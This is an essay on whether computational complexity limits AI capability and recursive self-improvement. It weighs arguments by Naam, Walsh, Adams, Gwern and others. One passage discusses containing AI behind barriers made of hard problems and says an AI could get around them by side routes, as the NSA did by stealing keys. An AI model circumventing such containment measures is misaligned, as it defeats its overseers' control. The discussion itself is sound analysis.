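*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted to be accurate and a human-level reasoner all at once. A human-level reasoner here is one that can solve whatever people can provably solve. The argument is closer to Turing's halting problem than to NP-hardness, and the theorem covers tasks such as verifying programs and planning.

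Such a conflict can arise with a program built to contradict the system. The program queries the system on whether the program itself will run forever. If the system outputs "yes", the program stops. If it outputs anything else, or nothing, the program runs forever. An accurate system cannot output "yes", because that would make the answer false. A person who trusts the system to be accurate can therefore work out that the program runs forever, but the system cannot correctly output that answer.

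The limit is real, but it has little to do with intelligence. The same trick works on people. Nobody can truthfully answer the question "Will you answer no to this question?", but if the person asked stays silent, anyone watching can see that the right answer is no.

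## The argument that complexity limits how capable AI can become

An AI system that had learned everything people know might still be unable to do much more than they can, if the remaining problems are too hard for AI as well. Several writers have based this argument on computational complexity. Some doubt that AI can become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people in nearly every field. Others expect superhuman AI but doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better successors faster and faster.

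The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, breaks the argument into eight steps before attacking it. A shorter version, with a premise about self-improvement, is:

1. Many valuable tasks contain NP-hard problems.
2. The computation that such problems need grows steeply with their size.
3. A system with much more intelligence or computing power can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than people can.
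4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, even in the long run.
5. Designing a more intelligent system is also a problem of this kind, so self-improvement slows down and stalls.

### Chemistry, dogs and wedding guests

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam put forward a popular version of this argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* in early 2014. He starts from chemistry. Modeling a molecule exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, but even the fastest and least accurate take time proportional to N² for a system of size N. These problems are still hard, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s.

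Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is an N² problem too. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, but that successor could design one only 19 per cent more intelligent again. Each factor is the square root of the one before (1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on). Together they multiply to 2, so no successor would be more than twice as intelligent as the first AI. Naam's real-life example is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors helped to design the next ones, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant.

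The AI researcher Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth, and *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six reasons. One is that a faster brain is not necessarily a more intelligent one, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Another comes from computational complexity, since even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with a problem that requires computation that grows faster than exponentially. Walsh concedes that much of this theory is about the worst case and that heuristics often work, but he expects some problems to be too hard even for a superhuman intelligence that accepts approximate answers.

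Keith Adams, who was involved in starting Facebook's AI laboratory FAIR in 2013, objects to the use of the word "intelligence" in this debate. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams argues that nobody can prove a bound on intelligence because it has no technical definition, whereas a hard problem is hard for every solver, however clever. Adams therefore thinks engineers could build barriers around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do against attackers, and that many more barriers would arise naturally. Adams concludes that fear of a godlike AI does not justify extreme measures such as halting research.

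The 2025 LessWrong post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives everyday examples of hard problems: arranging a meeting for a dozen people, seating wedding guests, packing a suitcase and planning errands. AI models do better on such tasks when they think for longer, but each further step in quality takes about twice as much thinking, which puts a practical limit on how much they can improve this way.

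### Worst cases and acceptable answers

NP-hardness applies to exact methods that must work on every input. A person or an AI system usually faces one particular input. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that they can exploit some regularity in that input, accept an approximation, or find a way to avoid the problem. The record of SAT solvers and tour-finding programs supports this reply, although they fail on some industrial problems.

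Many everyday examples are also too small to show a limit on AI. Ten errands have 3.6 million possible orders and fifteen have 1.3 trillion, but a computer that checks a billion orders a second can try every order of the fifteen in 22 minutes. Michael Held and Richard Karp published a faster method in 1962. It stores the best way to complete each partial set of stops and takes about seven million steps, or less than a hundredth of a second. Computers handle errands of this size much more easily than people do, so these examples illustrate an advantage of AI.

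In the comments on the 2025 post, one reader noted that a language model can recognise the packing problem and call a solver instead of working it out in words. The post's author replied that much of the difficulty lies in specifying what one wants, since few people could list the value of every item in their suitcase. That difficulty is real but unrelated to NP-hardness. The author also mostly agreed with Gwern and described complexity as a "soft limit" that applies in some circumstances.

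People often change a problem instead of solving it. The traveller can buy a bigger suitcase, and the owner of a warehouse whose robots see badly can put lines or barcodes on the floor. In Gwern's most striking example, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency got around encryption by planting hardware, tapping cables and stealing keys, without having to factor large numbers. An AI could get around Adams's barriers in a similar way. The barriers would also need puzzles as reliably hard as the ones cryptographers construct, and most natural problems are not guaranteed to be that hard.

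*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, applies the same reasoning to chess. Perfect play would require exhaustively searching a game tree too large for any computer, but a program can play much better than any human with far less computation. The report calls negative results from complexity theory potentially "quite vacuous" in practice, because they can be true and still leave room for excellent performance.

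A more useful negative result would show that a problem is hard to solve and also has no good approximate solution. Theorists have proved some results of this kind, such as the limit of seven-eighths for satisfying three-variable clauses, but nobody has proved one for curing a disease or running a company. Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can get may be to find one and run it.

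### Ten more units

Suppose the time needed to solve a problem doubles with each added unit of size. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a computer a thousand times faster can handle ten more units in the same time. If the old computer could manage 50 units, the new one can manage 60, and another thousandfold speedup raises the limit to 70. This is the most solid part of the complexity argument, but it depends on exponential growth. If the time grew as n², a thousandfold speedup would allow inputs about 32 times as large, and if it grew as n³, ten times as large.

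Whether ten units decide a contest depends on the contest. In these invented cases, one side has the old computer and the other has the new one:

| Contest | Old computer | New computer | Effect of the ten units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a 128-bit key | Can search 80 bits | Can search 90 bits | None |
| Planning routes with 40 stops | Can solve 50 stops exactly | Can solve 60 stops exactly | None |
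| Planning routes with 55 stops | Uses a heuristic | Finds the best route | A slightly shorter route |
| A game with a trap 25 moves ahead | Sees 20 moves ahead | Sees 30 moves ahead | The new computer wins |

The key is safe because its owner chose its size with a wide margin, and adding ten more bits would take almost no extra effort. In the game, neither player can make the trap deeper, and a player with a narrow lead wins as surely as one with a wide lead. An advantage of ten units matters most when one side can handle the problem and the other can't, or when the reward goes to whoever is ahead.

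Real chess shows how small advantages add up. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the leading program of 2016 was rated 3358. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent per game. Gwern calculates that, ignoring draws, the program would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches, because Carlsen would have to win three of the five games with a 6 per cent chance in each.

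Gwern also mentions a stock-market investor with an edge of 1 per cent a year, but this is a weaker example. Compounded over 50 years, the edge makes the investor about 64 per cent richer than a rival who started with the same sum, which is a large advantage but hardly a crushing one. Small advantages matter much more in markets where the winner takes nearly everything.

Better algorithms can do more than faster computers. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables can handle 40 variables in about a trillion steps. The best guarantee for 3-SAT before October 2026 was 1.307ⁿ steps, which, ignoring constants, allows 103 variables in the same number of steps. A thousandfold increase in computing adds ten variables to the original 40, while the better algorithm multiplies the number of variables by about 2.6, however many steps are available. This contradicts the computer scientist Yampolskiy's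 claim in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) that if P ≠ NP, progress on hard problems will come from "additional hardware resources not higher intelligence". Much of the past progress on integer programming also came from better software.

The size of the largest solvable problem is also a poor measure of what a system can accomplish. A million copies of an AI model can solve a million problems of ordinary size, even though together they cannot solve a problem with many more variables than one copy can. The novelist William Hertling, who agreed with Naam that an overnight explosion was unlikely, made this point in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). He imagined a first human-level AI that needs 10,000 computers. If hardware kept improving at its historical rate, 100 computers would be enough ten years later, and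 one would be enough ten years after that. Society could change enormously without any system becoming more intelligent than the first.

### Whether self-improvement stalls

In an earlier version of Naam's post, which Gwern quotes, the AI designs a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern replied that the AI could do better by copying itself. The updated version avoids this objection, but its ceiling still comes from the odd assumption that the size of each improvement depends only on the size of the previous one.

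In a more natural model, the AI keeps doing research. Suppose that reaching intelligence level n takes n² units of research in total, and that an AI at level n does n units a year. At level 10 it does 10 units a year, and reaching level 10.5 takes another 10.25. At level 100 it does 100 units a year, and reaching level 100.5 takes another 100.25. Either way, the AI gains about half a level a year. It keeps gaining at that rate, so its intelligence grows without limit, but steadily rather than explosively.

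Each doubling of intelligence takes less time than the one before if the research effort required grows more slowly than n, and more time if it grows faster. These cases correspond to the economists' r being above 1 and below 1, respectively, and Naam's N² corresponds to an r of 0.5. *the ai explosion might never happen* calls the first outcome a "software singularity" and the second a "software fizzle". Published estimates of r for AI fall on both sides of 1, so the premise that self-improvement stalls could be true or false, and P versus NP does not settle it.

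Naam considered exponential difficulty plausible too. If advancing from level n takes 2ⁿ units of research and the AI still does n units a year, going from level 10 to 11 takes about 100 years, and going from 20 to 21 takes more than 50,000. But these times depend on what a level means. If each level doubles the AI's research speed, an AI at level 10 does 1,024 units a year, and each new level takes one year. Research speed then grows exponentially despite the exponential difficulty. Walsh makes a similar point against the other side, that exponential growth in intelligence looks linear on a logarithmic scale. Unless the scale is specified, we can conclude little about whether progress will stop from the claim that intelligence is "exponentially hard" to increase.

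Walsh also argues that if each generation improves by half as much as the last, total intelligence will never more than double. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This is true, but the series grows so slowly that progress at that rate would look stalled. The first million terms add up to only about 14.4, and reaching 100 takes more than 10⁴³ terms.

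Yampolskiy's 2015 paper also reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that a program gains very little information by rewriting itself. If the program gets nothing from outside, anyone can reconstruct its millionth version from the original program and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write down. But this measure of information doesn't include running time. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go far better than people from the rules and games against itself. A short training program and its random numbers are enough to reconstruct everything AlphaZero learned, but someone who has only the training program still has to do all the computation.

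Testing may slow self-improvement more than complexity does, although it doesn't limit how far the improvement can go. Hertling imagines an AI that wants to try 1,000 ideas, each of which takes ten hours of training and two hours of tests. If it has to try them one at a time, a single round takes 1.4 years. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) includes the same kind of delay in a simulation, in which an agent can invest in abilities that speed up later discoveries but has to spend a fixed time testing each one. Experiments on living organisms also cannot run faster than the organisms' biology allows.

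Improvement could also end early. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power. An intelligence explosion could stop at either limit, well below the highest intelligence possible, and still leave AI far ahead of people.

### Is a mind too hard to find?

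*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an essay on LessWrong, claims instead that the intractable problem is finding a program for general intelligence. The essay scores programs by their average performance across a very wide range of problems, with more weight on simple problems. It conjectures that finding the highest-scoring program takes time exponential in the program's length.

Evolution found such a program with limited resources. The essay accepts that this was an absurdly unlikely event, which we notice only because we are its result, an explanation Guerzhoy found hard to believe. Most of the brain could have evolved in the usual way, while one "hard module" appeared by chance, perhaps after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Engineers would then be unable to invent this module and would have to copy it from the brain.

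The conjecture concerns the best program of a given length, but a useful AI only has to be good enough. Readers of the essay raised this objection and several others. Octopuses, dolphins and some birds are fairly intelligent but not closely related to people, so less of human intelligence has to be explained by a lucky accident. Computers at the time could already beat people at chess and scheduling but could not move through a jungle as a chimpanzee does, which suggests that the step from chimpanzee to human was not the hard one.

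*10 quick takes about AGI* treats evolution as an upper limit on how hard it is to find algorithms for general reasoning, because blind mutation and selection found them. The essay's appeal to luck is meant to avoid this limit, and no observation of our own planet can rule luck out. The essay's practical prediction has done badly, however. Developers have built language models that can prove new theorems, and they did so without mapping anyone's brain. A defender could say that the models picked up the hard module from human writing. That would save the story about evolution, but it would also mean that copying the module is far easier than the essay supposed.

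### Limits on everyone and limits on the gap

P ≠ NP would set an absolute limit on people and machines alike, but it would not determine how far machines can surpass people. That depends on how close people already are to the best possible performance.

Checkers, chess and the walking tour of Korean bars all become intractable as they grow, but they differ widely in how much room they leave for improvement. Computers have found perfect play in checkers, so, as Yampolskiy notes, no further improvement is possible. For the bar tour, a superintelligence could have shortened a heuristic's first route by less than a thousandth. In chess, the best human falls far short of the best possible play, which leaves room for a crushing advantage.

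To establish a limit on how far AI can surpass people, someone would have to show what the best possible performance is and how close people come to it. Lower bounds on tour length do this for the Korean bar tour. Nobody has anything comparable for scientific research, business strategy or persuasion.

Gwern argues that animal brains make a small gap unlikely. A mouse has 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat is not obviously ten times as clever as a mouse, so returns to extra neurons seem to diminish. Yet humans, with 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have transformed the planet. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because people also have language and the knowledge of earlier generations, and would be much less powerful without them even with the same number of neurons.

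### What the critics can still say

Gwern's essay includes a parable in which two worms, with 302 neurons each, debate whether a cleverer creature is possible. The sceptical worm complains that the other is appealing to ignorance by suggesting that mazes may have faster solutions and that there may be food worms cannot reach. Gwern means the complaint to sound foolish, but it has some force, because most of the replies to the complexity argument show only that no theorem limits AI at a useful level, not that AI will get far above the human level on any particular task.

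More effort does bring diminishing returns on some tasks. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements keep growing. If they double every two days, making the measurements a thousand times more precise extends a useful forecast by ten doublings, or 20 days, and the next thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proofs, code and chess, but much less in an open-ended world, where a system has to gather data by acting. A superintelligence might be no better at forecasting the weather on a date two years ahead than a person with a table of averages.

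Gwern's answer, borrowed from von Neumann, is to control what one cannot predict. A driver cannot predict every gust of wind but can correct the steering after each one. This works when the system responds to small corrections and the controller can act on it. It would not help a company that wants to know next year's oil price but is too small to influence it.

Ciphers are the other good example. A stream cipher can produce endless output from a short key, and no known method efficiently predicts the next bit without the key. *10 quick takes about AGI* predicts that some ciphers will withstand even a superintelligence, but questions whether this matters if the superintelligence can get what it wants by other means. That reply assumes that other means exist. If the key is kept in a locked room, for example, the attacker could try to steal it, which may or may not be easier than breaking the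 cipher.

Errors compound, just as advantages do. A plan of 100 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of working, succeeds only 37 per cent of the time if a single failure ruins it. An AI that can notice and repair its mistakes avoids most of this loss. The calculation therefore counts more against plans that have to work on the first attempt than against capable AI in general.

### The premises after 2026

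The events of 2026 bear on all five premises, though unevenly:

| Premise | Evidence from 2026 | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable tasks contain NP-hard problems | Solving time grew exponentially for about a fifth of 766 hardware-verification problems | How often other valuable tasks produce hard inputs |
| Their cost grows steeply | The new 3-SAT algorithms are no faster at usable sizes, and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture confirmed several limits on approximation | Whether P ≠ NP |
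| More intelligence solves only slightly larger problems | AI models settled questions that specialists had left open for years, often with a few hours of computing | Whether this extends to tasks without a fast, reliable test |
| Slightly better solutions bring small rewards | AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity and improved one company's routes by 10.4 per cent | Which contests a narrow lead decides |
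| Self-improvement stalls | METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and saw no strong diminishing returns | Whether r is above 1, and for how long |

Recent results have most weakened the premise that more intelligence helps little. Nathan Myhrvold, whom Gwern quotes, once reassured mathematicians that they would never lack work, because some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers. Finding proofs is NP-hard in general, as Gödel's question about n-symbol proofs suggests, yet it is now one of the things AI does best. Evidently, either the proofs people care about were not the hard cases, or the models had learned enough to narrow the search.

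The claim that the required computation grows steeply has held up much better, despite October's refutations. Adams can point out that NIST's new encryption standards are still secure at the sizes in use. But the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in other codes in December show the risk of relying on barriers based on problems that people only believe to be hard.

The evidence on rewards is the most limited. A company that saves 10 per cent on its routes gains a lot if its profit margin is 3 per cent, but much less if its rivals can buy the same software a month later.
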